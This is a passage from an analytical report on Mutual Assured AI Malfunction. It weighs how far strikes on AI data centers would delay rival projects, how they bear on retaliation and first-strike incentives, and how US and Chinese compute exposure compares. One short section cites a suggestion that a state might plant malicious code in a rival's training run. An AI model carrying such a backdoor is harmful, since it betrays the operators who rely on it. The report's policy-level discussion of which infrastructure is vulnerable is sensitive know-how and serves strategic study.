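These figures assume that all three companies grow fourfold and can install the new chips, which they can't do if the attacker has destroyed the buildings meant for them. The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable, so it understates the damage to a single huge training run, which might not fit on the remaining chips. But it overstates the damage to a developer willing to move chips from paying customers to its researchers.

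Eric Schmidt's bombing scenario involved a lead of about six months. Losing half its compute would at first cost the leader roughly all of such a lead, but it could regain much of the lead within a year unless the attacker struck again.

The finished model would probably survive all of this, because weights are easy to copy and Amazon's customers lost data for good only if they had no copy elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites able to run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

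### What makes a project harder to stop

The simplest protection is to own or rent compute in many places. The largest AI companies already do this for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. But a training run at a single campus is still vulnerable to an attack on that campus, however many others the company uses.

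Engineers can connect several campuses and train one model across all of them. Epoch calls this uncommon and says that developers have demonstrated it only below the scale of the most advanced models. This is difficult because long-distance links are slower than the cables inside a building. Developers have a strong reason to solve the problem whether or not anyone threatens them. Clancy and Naugle cite an earlier Epoch estimate that one campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A network of sites drawing 2 to 45 gigawatts in total could support up to 2 × 10³⁰, almost seven times the upper limit for a single campus.

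Spreading a training run over several sites can also make it easier to stop. If the run needs five sites and each has a 90 percent chance of escaping disruption, the chance that all five escape is 59 percent. If the run can continue on any four, the chance that it keeps going is 92 percent. Spreading the run out therefore helps only if it is designed to tolerate the loss of a site. A developer pressed for time may prefer to use every chip at full speed and take the risk.

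Burying a compute site protects its chips better than its ability to keep running. The heat from a site like Colossus 2 has to reach the open air or a body of water. Clancy and Naugle say that server racks drawing more than about 100 kilowatts, as AI racks increasingly do, need liquid cooling. A company could put the racks under rock, but the grid connection and some of the cooling equipment would have to stay at the surface. An attack on a buried site might therefore stop the work for weeks without destroying the chips. Burial would still benefit the owner greatly, because the chips are the most expensive part of the site.

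Putting Meta's Prometheus site underground would cost roughly $1.2 billion, or 6 percent of the $19.6 billion that the site had cost by early 2026. This assumes Clancy and Naugle's estimate of 590,000 square feet for the site and the $2,000 per square foot quoted by Larry Hall, the Kansas bunker builder. Hall's figure may not hold for a building that has to shed hundreds of megawatts of heat, but a rich company could afford even three times that price.

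Construction time is a bigger obstacle to building underground than expense. Hall thought such a site would take more than three years to build. Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now. A bunker started today and designed to match Colossus 2 would be well behind the leading sites by the time it opened. Burial makes more sense for a reserve of chips that could keep a finished model running than for chips used to train the next one.

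### Hundreds of targets or one power plant

Mazarr thinks an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets, while *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says much less would be enough. The estimates differ so much partly because Mazarr describes a campaign against a country's whole AI industry, while the paper describes an attack on one dangerous project.

Epoch's data support Mazarr's number for the larger task. The 99 sites it tracks, most of them American, have a combined computing capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest account for 28 percent of that, so an attacker who started with the largest sites would have to disable between 11 and 34 to remove half of the total. But in March 2026 these 99 sites held only about 26 percent of the world's AI compute. The rest was probably in smaller data centers that Epoch had not counted, so anyone who wanted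 to cripple a country's AI as a whole would soon face hundreds of targets.

An attacker would need to disable far fewer sites to target a single company. Disabling one campus at the end of 2025 would have removed up to half of Anthropic's compute, and disabling two in the same city would have removed most of xAI's. A rival that only wants to spoil one training run may need to disable just one site, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, is right that this is well within a major power's means.

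The number of targets would grow after the first attack. Epoch AI estimates that the five richest AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also finds that five cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of that compute. A government that considered a project vital could tell one of those companies to make room for it. The attacker would then have to find the project again and strike somewhere else. One attack might stop the project for a month, but a two-year halt could require something like the campaign that Mazarr thinks impossible without nuclear weapons.

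Intelligence recursion may be especially hard to stop by destroying particular sites. The 10,000 AI researchers imagined by Hendrycks and colleagues could run in different buildings, because separate copies can work on separate problems. They would still need large clusters to train each new model they designed, so the largest sites would remain a bottleneck. But if experiments came to matter more than giant training runs, the research could continue in a dozen ordinary data centers even after an attacker destroyed Colossus 2.

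The evidence suggests that a project is easy to interrupt, as MAIM's proponents argue, but hard to stop for good, as Mazarr argues. On this evidence, an attack would delay a project by weeks or months, and it is an open question whether that would be enough to deter anyone. Such a delay might be enough if the leading country were only slightly ahead or if the attacker could repeat the attack at will. To repeat cyber sabotage, the attacker would need access that the victim had not found and closed.

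To settle most of this question, a developer could measure how long the sudden loss of its largest site would delay its next model. It could switch the site off for two weeks and see how much of the work its engineers could restart elsewhere, but at the rent Anthropic has agreed to pay in Memphis, this could waste nearly $600 million. The developer could investigate more cheaply by shutting one building, counting its spare transformers and cooling equipment, and asking suppliers in writing how soon they could replace the rest.

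If a first strike would delay AI development by only a few weeks, it would achieve little, and the threat of one would not deter a government with a comfortable lead. If the delay would be a year, both the hopes of MAIM's supporters and the fears of their critics become much more plausible. Companies would have good reason to keep the figure secret, since an enemy could use it to judge whether an attack was worthwhile. Outsiders can watch for the first frontier model trained across several campuses, and for Amazon's next report on Bahrain.

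## Whether a strike on compute removes the power to retaliate

Delaying a rival's AI project by several months would be a serious setback for the rival, but the incentive to strike first depends on how well the rival can retaliate afterward. If it can retaliate as strongly as before, the attacker gains time in the AI race but invites a reprisal. If the strike weakens the rival's ability to retaliate, the attacker also becomes safer, so each side has a reason to strike first.

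### Hostages and weapons

A strike reduces the enemy's power to retaliate if it destroys weapons, such as bombers on the ground, but not if it destroys only hostages, such as cities under MAD. A compute site is a hostage because its owner has spent billions of dollars on it and businesses rely on it. It also becomes a weapon if armed forces need it to fight.

Iran has treated data centers as targets for retaliation. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had threatened to attack Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, describes such attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain. Iran also fired at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions.

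By late July Iran was giving a different reason for targeting Amazon's hub in Bahrain, saying that Amazon supported the American military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted*. The reason affects the timing of an attack. A government that sees a data center as a hostage has reason to wait, because a hostage is useful only while it is unharmed, but a government that sees it as a weapon has reason to destroy it as early as possible.

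The advantage of striking first depends on how much of the victim's power to retaliate the strike destroys, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that either country would lose 100 units of value if its compute were destroyed, that a victim with all its forces intact could inflict the same loss in return, and that the fighting stops after one exchange. If the first strike destroys a share *d* of the victim's power to retaliate, the victim loses 100 units and the attacker loses 100 × (1 − *d*). The attacker therefore loses **100 × *d*** less than the victim.

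### When retaliation does not depend on the sites

American and Chinese nuclear missiles do not depend on commercial AI data centers. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that governments can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A submarine at sea could still fire its missiles after a strike destroyed every large compute site in its home country.

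Most conventional missiles would survive too, and so would existing cyber footholds. These are inside the attacker's network, and a small team can use them from ordinary computers, so bombing the victim's data centers would not remove them. The victim's hackers may still lose their access for other reasons.

If *d* is zero, the gap is zero, because the victim can do equal damage in return and both countries suffer the same loss. If the victim can do three times as much damage in return, the attacker loses 300 and the victim loses 100, so striking first is worse than being struck first. In Schelling's model of reciprocal fear, a frightened government would gain almost nothing by attacking, because its strike would not weaken the attack it fears.

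This resembles MAD, except that each side threatens something much less valuable. No government could replace its largest cities, but a rich one might replace a data center within two years. If each side could destroy only compute, a government might accept the loss to win the AI race. Most of the restraint would have to come from fear of the other side's missiles. Sabotage would also be riskier for a government trying to enforce MAIM, because the victim could still retaliate with every weapon it had before.

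### When armed forces run on the sites

A strike on compute partly disarms the victim if its forces depend on the struck sites, but less than their use of AI might suggest. Suppose a country's cyber command gets 40 percent of its output from AI that runs at those sites. If backups restore three-quarters of that work in time to retaliate, the command loses 10 percent of its output. Without backups, it loses 40 percent. Two armed forces that use AI equally heavily could therefore give an attacker very different incentives to strike.

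The average can also hide an uneven loss. Suppose a strike cripples a country's cyber forces and slows its choice of bombing targets, but leaves its nuclear missiles untouched. The country could still destroy its attacker, but would hardly want to over a data center. It would have lost the smaller responses that a rival might expect it to use. An attacker could bet that the country wouldn't respond, while the country might feel forced to choose between not responding and using nuclear weapons.

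An attacker could also disarm a country without damaging any buildings. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have, leaving the United States unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. The claim alone might be enough, since engineers cannot easily prove that a model contains nothing harmful. But a government that distrusts its AI can go back to older methods if its staff still know them.

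### How far American forces depended on compute sites

The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that this contract is worth up to $9 billion and covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), points out that both this system and the military's effort to connect sensors and weapons across all its services rely on the same commercial power and servers as industry. FPRI concludes that the boundary between civilian compute and military command "has effectively vanished."

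That overstates the danger from a single strike. If civilian and military users need the same transformers, a shortage will hurt both, but a missile strike on one commercial campus won't necessarily stop military command. Silicon Canals goes further and suggests that one group of data centers in Virginia might handle classified Pentagon data alongside Netflix and hospital records. This is doubtful because Amazon and Microsoft run separate regions, cut off from the public internet, for secret and top-secret work. Unclassified work such as routine logistics is more likely to share a building with civilian customers.

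American forces used AI heavily in the war with Iran. Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, uses Anthropic's Claude, according to Fox News' *AI war in Iran has brought conflict to Silicon Valley*, an opinion article that collects other outlets' reporting. The article cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also quotes retired admiral Mark Montgomery as saying the military was processing about a thousand targets a day, each in under four hours. People still approved the final targets.

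According to the same article, Palantir's chief executive said Claude was still running inside the system after the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The military apparently could not, or did not want to, replace the model quickly. But relying on the model does not mean relying on a particular building, because the military can run copies wherever it has enough suitable chips.

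Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites came closest to a real test. TechRadar's article on Stokes claims that they knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but offers no evidence. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* more cautiously notes that it is unclear how the military used the sites and that the military's cloud operations may have run from outside the region. On March 11, ten days after the first strikes, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said in a video that AI tools were helping his forces sift through data in seconds. Cooper had good reason to hide a weakness, but his account is hard to reconcile with a serious loss.

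Iran also attacked targets whose loss weakens an air force directly. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reported hits on radar systems, satellite communications and essential aircraft at American bases in five countries. A base without radar has less warning of the next missile, no matter how much compute it can access. For an enemy trying to weaken American airpower that spring, these were better targets than data centers.

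The backups include the three other cloud companies and the separate classified regions. The Washington Times also describes portable AI data centers that the military could send to the front. None of this shows how much work could move or how long that would take, and the Pentagon has good reason to keep that secret. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes a retired general who called a wartime shortage of compute "catastrophic." Losing several sites might cause such a shortage, but losing one probably would not.

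The Atlantic Council (2026) writes that Western cloud companies have enough capacity for Ukraine, but that Ukrainian forces may not be able to reach it fast enough while Russia attacks their connections. An enemy that wants to disarm a country with well-protected compute may therefore do better to attack cables, satellites and radio links than data centers.

### How far Chinese forces depended on compute sites

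Most of the evidence about China comes from purchasing documents, which show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants more clearly than what it depends on. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that the PLA was adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that military experts hoped to use them throughout command, communications and intelligence. A Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025) found interest in robot dogs that scout in packs and in drone swarms that track targets by themselves.

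Many of these projects were small. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes PLA requests with modest budgets and deadlines of three to six months, apparently meant to attract commercial suppliers. A military that buys this way is experimenting widely and is unlikely to have rebuilt its command system around one huge cluster of chips.

In *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), the private intelligence company Strider says that large new AI data centers in China are already serving military applications. But "serving" could cover anything from storing maintenance records to guiding weapons, and only the loss of something like weapons guidance would make retaliation much harder.

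DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so the PLA can run copies on its own servers without the company's data centers. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* suggests that a light six-wheeled military vehicle could carry a computer able to sort images and plan short routes by itself. China also has many sites for larger systems. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers in 2023. Most could not run the largest models, so the total overstates the number of usable backups.

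Neither country seems likely to lose most of its power to retaliate if a few of its largest AI sites went down. The country that was hit might choose targets more slowly and conduct fewer cyber operations. A strike on compute in 2026 would probably have destroyed something the target country feared losing, but only a small part of its ability to retaliate. This is an inference from incomplete evidence, since both governments keep the important details secret.

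### When the strike removes a future weapon

Rivals of a country close to superintelligence could face a different problem, because a strike would remove something that might disarm them later. Suppose a trailing country would lose 400 if the leader won the race, and thinks the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning. Its expected loss from waiting is 200. If a strike would bring a reprisal that adds a loss of 100 but lower the leader's chance to 20 percent, the expected loss is 100 + 80, or 180, so attacking is slightly better. If the strike causes only a short delay, lowering the leader's chance to 45 percent, the expected loss is 280, which is worse than waiting.

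The trailing country is tempted to strike because peace has become worse for it, which makes this a motive for preventive attack. The temptation does not come from fear of being struck first, because the gap between striking first and being struck first is still zero. If the leader attacked, the trailing country could still strike back at the leader's project, so it would suffer the same 100 in damage and lower the leader's chance by just as much as if it had struck first.

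The pressure to preempt returns if the leader can destroy its rival's means of sabotage. A leader that expects an attack has little reason to bomb the trailing country's data centers, but it would want to find and close the footholds that threaten its own. If the leader could do this while inflicting damage of 100, the trailing country would lose 300 if it waited too long and 180 if it struck first. The gap is now 120, even though neither country's weapons run on its compute sites.

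*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, divides two countries' approach to AGI into four phases: both are pursuing it, one is about to succeed, only one has it, and both have it. An attack on a country that is about to succeed would target a weapon it does not yet have. Once that country has AGI, an attack might disarm it, but the country might also retaliate with AGI if the attack failed or if copies of the model survived elsewhere. A government that had already decided to attack would therefore have reason to do so before its rival had AGI.

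Stokes argues that AGI would not bring geopolitical dominance by itself, because its owner would have to apply it to specific tasks at an acceptable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. If months or years pass between the first AGI and the first useful weapon, rivals have more time to respond without violence, which is a reason to delay a strike. He recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Theft would narrow China's lead without destroying anything, which makes open retaliation less likely.

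He adds that the phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. The attacker might then think it was stopping an unfinished project when it was attacking a working weapon, or the reverse.

Whether that weapon could ever threaten nuclear retaliation is disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, edited by Jim Mitre, Michael C. Horowitz and others, includes differing views. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could threaten retaliation. He thinks an attack by tiny drones that set off small explosions to block missile launches would probably miss enough missiles to leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

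### Whether the victim would retaliate

A victim that can retaliate may still decide not to. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back when Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007. But many American officials believed Iran responded to Stuxnet with later cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company. When the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning.

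Each of these attacks hit an unfinished or suspected weapons program and left the victim's existing forces intact, so they are fairly similar to a strike on an AI project. They suggest that victims often choose limited retaliation. But all three countries were much weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. Iran was also far less restrained in 2026, when it faced a sustained bombing campaign. A government that believed an attack on its AI project would lead to its own permanent subjugation might respond more like Iran in 2026 than Syria in 2007.

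American policy leaves room for a severe response. In 2011 the United States reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by any necessary means, including military force. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review listed major non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure among the extreme circumstances in which the country might consider using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 review referred more vaguely to a narrow range of strategic attacks. None of these documents sets a threshold for responding to an attack on an AI data center.

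China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Under that promise, it could answer a conventional strike on a data center only with conventional weapons or cyberattacks. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a reply to Stokes in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, hints that the response could be nuclear. It points out that both countries are nuclear powers and says the meaning of a call for such strikes "needs no elaboration." The article is commentary, not doctrine, but it suggests that China would not treat the bombing of a data center as a minor incident.

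In 2015 the United States and China backed a United Nations norm against using cyberattacks to damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is not binding, and each accuses the other of preparing to violate it. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) describes one such exchange in August. The US Justice Department and the FBI had seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers used to target American infrastructure. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the National Security Agency had attacked China's National Time Service Center and prepared the means to disrupt it. If either accusation is true, at least one country has a means of cyber retaliation that might survive a strike on its AI sites.

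Stokes thinks cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation because governments already tolerate some cyberattacks as normal conduct short of war, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article that quotes his report. Bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed in their relations. The distinction is sensible, but governments have so far tolerated mostly spying and limited disruption, and neither country has knowingly lost a project that its leaders thought would decide the course of the century.

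According to Dir.bg, the report does not consider how China would probably respond if the United States bombed its data centers. Stokes does recommend an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he also wants officials to work out what intelligence would justify stronger measures. The exercise would be of little use unless one team played China and could retaliate as it liked.

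Delaney treats retaliation as one of the main uncertainties in MAIM. Assuming that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months. He also gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The other 40 percent includes both retaliation and American companies carrying on in better-protected sites.

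He also thinks China could make retaliation less likely by limiting its own AI program. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have good reason to see the sabotage as a bid for dominance. An attacker that stopped its own work could more plausibly claim that it only wanted to prevent a disaster, though the victim would want proof.

### What would turn a hostage into a weapon

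Compute sites would become part of a country's retaliatory forces if its armed forces lost the ability to operate without them. Georgetown researchers cited by The Decoder warn that the PLA might use AI decision systems to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. The American military requires human judgment in the use of such systems, but this requirement does not preserve the skills needed to work without them. If planners go ten years without choosing targets by hand, they may be unable to carry out a backup plan that requires it.

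The effect of a strike also depends on the size of the models. A small model on a vehicle or ship keeps working after a distant data center is destroyed, but a model that needs tens of thousands of chips can run in only a few places. If the computing power that the best military AI needs keeps growing faster than what forces can carry, those forces will depend more on large sites.

Cyber operations may be the first form of retaliation to depend on large compute clusters. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports, based on PLA procurement documents, that the PLA has already sought advanced chips for cyber operations. Human hackers can work from almost anywhere, but if thousands of AI agents did the same work from one cluster, destroying it could remove the victim's best way of answering a cyberattack in kind.

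Defensive uses would create a similar temptation. Suppose a country used AI at three large sites to track enemy submarines and direct its missile interceptors. Its rival might attack those sites to make its own nuclear deterrent credible again and so restore MAD, but the victim would see the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

Governments can limit these dangers by keeping military systems in separate buildings, with enough spare capacity to keep operating if one is lost. Delaney suggests building data centers away from important military sites so that an attack is less likely to escalate. Balents (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that the data center industry can no longer present itself as neutral. Separation would at least make it clearer which buildings are no longer neutral. But a dedicated military AI site is also an obvious target,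 so its owner would need several.

A military could measure how much it depends on its main AI site by switching the site off for a week during an exercise and counting the missions it could no longer carry out. Its rivals won't see the result, so they will judge its dependence by what it says in public. American commanders and contractors have praised AI for speeding up the war with Iran. The Fox News article argues that Iran drew the obvious conclusion that if American military power depends on servers, it should destroy them.

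## When one side's AI infrastructure is more exposed than the other's

The examples so far have assumed that either country would lose 100 units of value if it lost its compute. But the United States has several times as much AI compute as China, so it has more to lose, though it can also buy replacements more easily. If one side is much more vulnerable than the other, the word "mutual" in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction may be an overstatement.

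### How the two countries compare

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes chips China makes for itself. In Epoch AI's data on large chip clusters for May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters and China 15 percent. The two datasets count different things, so the lower figure for China doesn't mean it has lost a third of its share.

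China's total compute is uncertain because many of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

American AI sites are far bigger than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about one-eighteenth as many as Colossus 2 in the United States. But each site holds a similar share of its country's compute. Horinger has at most about 4 percent of China's, and Colossus 2 has about 4 percent of America's if the world total grows as fast in 2026 as Epoch expected. China is also spreading its sites out. Sinolytics' *China's AI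 compute centers* counts more than 30 cities that are developing AI compute centers, although many of the centers in the west of the country still do general-purpose computing and storage. Neither country looks clearly easier to cripple, but a single successful attack would destroy much more compute in the United States.

America's main advantage is its ability to replace what it loses. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000, less than 4 percent as many. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, limits how many chips Huawei can finish, and Epoch assumes Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts this year. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12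 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei processor. Its Taiwanese competitor TSMC takes about three months for similar technology.

Suppose attacks had destroyed 80 percent of each country's compute at the end of 2025. The United States would have lost about 11.5 million H100 equivalents, which Nvidia could replace in six months at its 2026 production rate. China would have lost about 1.6 million, which would take Huawei 22 months to replace at its 2026 rate. These estimates assume that all of each company's production goes to replacing the losses. They leave out Google's and Amazon's chips for the United States, and imports and smuggling for China. CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Stokes's report, says chip production already limits how fast anyone can add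 AI compute and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

The American advantage depends on Taiwan. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and a war between the United States and China would probably start over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. If a blockade stopped those factories, Nvidia would have few chips to ship, while China's SMIC could keep making its slower ones. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But it traced chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, so the figure describes whole economies. Losing chip shipments could hurt an American AI developer much more than the American economy as a whole.

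Evidence on electricity is thinner. JPMorganChase lists "vast energy infrastructure" among China's strengths in AI, and China needs it. Judging by Epoch's figures, Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per H100 equivalent as Colossus 2. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest data centers proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own electricity. A blackout on the public grid wouldn't stop them, but an attacker would know which power plant to hit.

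Outsiders can probably follow American projects more easily than Chinese ones. Satellites reveal a good deal about a known site. Epoch AI concluded that one Horinger building was operating, partly because images showed blurred cooling fans and cars parked out front. Finding the sites is harder. Epoch estimates that the data centers on its list held 45 percent of the world's AI compute by November, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent, but when the list had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds for similar reasons. American intelligence agencies presumably know about more sites, but satellites can't show what the chips are being used for.

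China may have a better view of American AI projects than the United States has of Chinese ones. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, consider all the leading American AI companies "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence. They think Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies. The report argues for a secure national project, and much of its evidence comes from unnamed insiders. If they are right, poor security reassures Beijing about American projects more than it reassures Washington about Chinese ones.

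American data centers have another weakness that China's do not share. Harris and Harris point out that American data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components, that many of these components could be equipped for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

### An illustrative exchange of attacks

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the United States has 75, China 15 and everyone else 10. This split is close to Epoch's for May 2025, but the losses in the table are invented.

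| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Each loses 80 percent | 15 | 3 | 5 to 1 |
| Each loses 12 units | 63 | 3 | 21 to 1 |
| Only the United States loses 80 percent | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 |
| Only China loses 80 percent | 75 | 3 | 25 to 1 |

If each country loses the same share of its compute, the United States loses 60 units and China only 12, but their relative positions in the race do not change. If each loses the same amount, China is nearly out of the race, while the United States has lost less than a sixth of its compute. China therefore loses ground in an exchange of attacks unless it destroys about five times as much compute as it loses. The size of American sites makes this more plausible, since an attack on Colossus 2 would destroy 18 times as much compute as an attack on Horinger.

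China would gain more than the United States from an unanswered strike, because China would close the gap completely and the United States is already far ahead. A Chinese government that expected no reply in kind would be strongly tempted to strike, but a proportionate American reply would restore the old ratio and leave China with 3 units instead of 15.

The ratio matters less if building superintelligence takes some minimum amount of compute. Suppose it takes 20 units, so that only the United States could build it before the attacks. After each side loses 80 percent of its compute, neither can. If China wanted only to stop the United States, it would have succeeded while losing 12 units of its own. If each side had lost 12 units instead, the American project could continue.

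Rebuilding then favors the United States. At the replacement rates above, it would be back to 75 units in six months, when China would have only about 6. The US advantage would grow from 5 to 1 right after the exchange to about 12 to 1. But if the fighting also stopped TSMC's factories, the United States might stay near 15 units for years.

If both powers lost 80 percent of their compute, the 10 units held by countries that stayed out of the exchange would make up more than a third of the world's total, up from a tenth. That gives Washington and Beijing a shared reason to hesitate, but some other governments might welcome a fight between them.

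### American compute in other countries

More of the compute that American companies use may soon be abroad. Uptime Institute found that North America's share of the power planned for giant new data centers fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Companies will not build all of these proposed data centers. Stargate UAE, the site that Iran threatened, is the first gigawatt of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 percent of the world's compute by 2031, roughly twice Europe's share.

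Sites abroad give American developers spare capacity that would survive an attack on the United States. But, like Amazon's sites in the Gulf, they may be easier for an enemy to reach, and an enemy can bomb them without bombing American territory. If 10 of America's 75 units were abroad and an enemy destroyed them all, America's ratio to China would fall only from 5:1 to 4.3:1. Washington might reasonably decide that this loss was not worth a war. An enemy that expected this would see foreign sites as a low-risk way to hurt the United States or test how it responds.

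A Gulf government that welcomed a data center for the investment may find that the site is now a target in a dispute between other countries. The host would have to live with the consequences of an attack, but it has less say than Washington over how the dispute goes. Epoch AI expects that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide construction of compute, but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

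China depends on foreign compute too. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centers outside China, as Epoch AI explains in its smuggling report. The United States could end much of this access by changing the rules, without attacking anything.

### States with little AI to lose

Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing but now have only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. Most countries have even less, and some of them have capable hackers and long-range missiles. Delaney suggests in passing that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading AI project, because it cannot otherwise compete. He offers no evidence that Russia plans to do so.

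Suppose everyone else has 10 units in total, and Russia has 1 of them. Destroying 80 percent of Russia's share would remove only 0.8 units, so threatening its data centers would achieve almost nothing. An effective threat would have to target something else, and Russia's nuclear weapons make such threats dangerous to carry out. Russia's aims might also differ from China's. China may hope to catch up, which would give it some interest in keeping the AI industry running on both sides of the Pacific. Russia has little prospect of winning and might fear an American superintelligence and a Chinese one about equally.

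MAIM's supporters want the leading AI powers to agree on which kinds of sabotage they will tolerate. Such an agreement would not bind Russia, and neither power could enforce it by threatening Russian compute. Russia's other ties may restrain it more. For example, it relies heavily on trade with China, so it would have to be very frightened to attack a Chinese project, but an American project has no such protection.

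### Whether the imbalance weakens deterrence

People usually worry that the country with less exposed infrastructure will strike more readily because it has less to lose. Suppose China has 15 units of compute and the United States has 75, with each unit worth 1. Either government would gain 30 by wrecking the other's project, and the victim can retaliate only by destroying 80 percent of the attacker's compute. China would lose 12 by attacking and come out ahead, while the United States would lose 60 and should hold back. The threat of retaliation against data centers would then deter only the United States.

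Harris and Harris describe what this could look like, based on interviews with national security professionals. An American company comes close to building superintelligence. China copies what it needs, sabotages the company in a way it can deny, and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. Delaney notes that this plan could falter because China may have too little compute to compete even with the same models.

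The calculation also assumes that a unit of compute is worth the same in both countries. China's chips are scarcer and harder to replace, so losing 12 of its 15 units could hurt it more than losing 12 units would hurt the United States. If each Chinese unit were worth three American ones, China would lose the equivalent of 36 American units in the retaliation, and attacking would no longer be to its advantage.

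Arguably, the imbalance also hardly matters. Deterrence by denial can work in one direction, so China only needs the ability to wreck an American bid for superintelligence. The United States can also retaliate against an attack with missiles or sanctions aimed at other assets. If this added 50 to China's losses in the original example, its total loss would be 62, and an attack worth 30 would make no sense.

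This defense relies on the United States' willingness to follow through. Delaney says a public American commitment to severe retaliation would make China more afraid of escalation, and he recommends one to readers who would rather have the United States race than have MAIM succeed. For MAIM's supporters, the drawback is that such a commitment would also weaken China's threat against dangerous American projects.

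The claim that the imbalance hardly matters seems stronger when a country is making a real bid for superintelligence. A Chinese leadership that believed its survival was at stake would care little whether it stood to lose 12 units of compute or 60. The worry about unequal exposure is more convincing when the stakes are lower. A government that only wants to slow a competitor, or to punish the United States in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, will notice that the United States has an unusual amount of wealth in a few large data centers.

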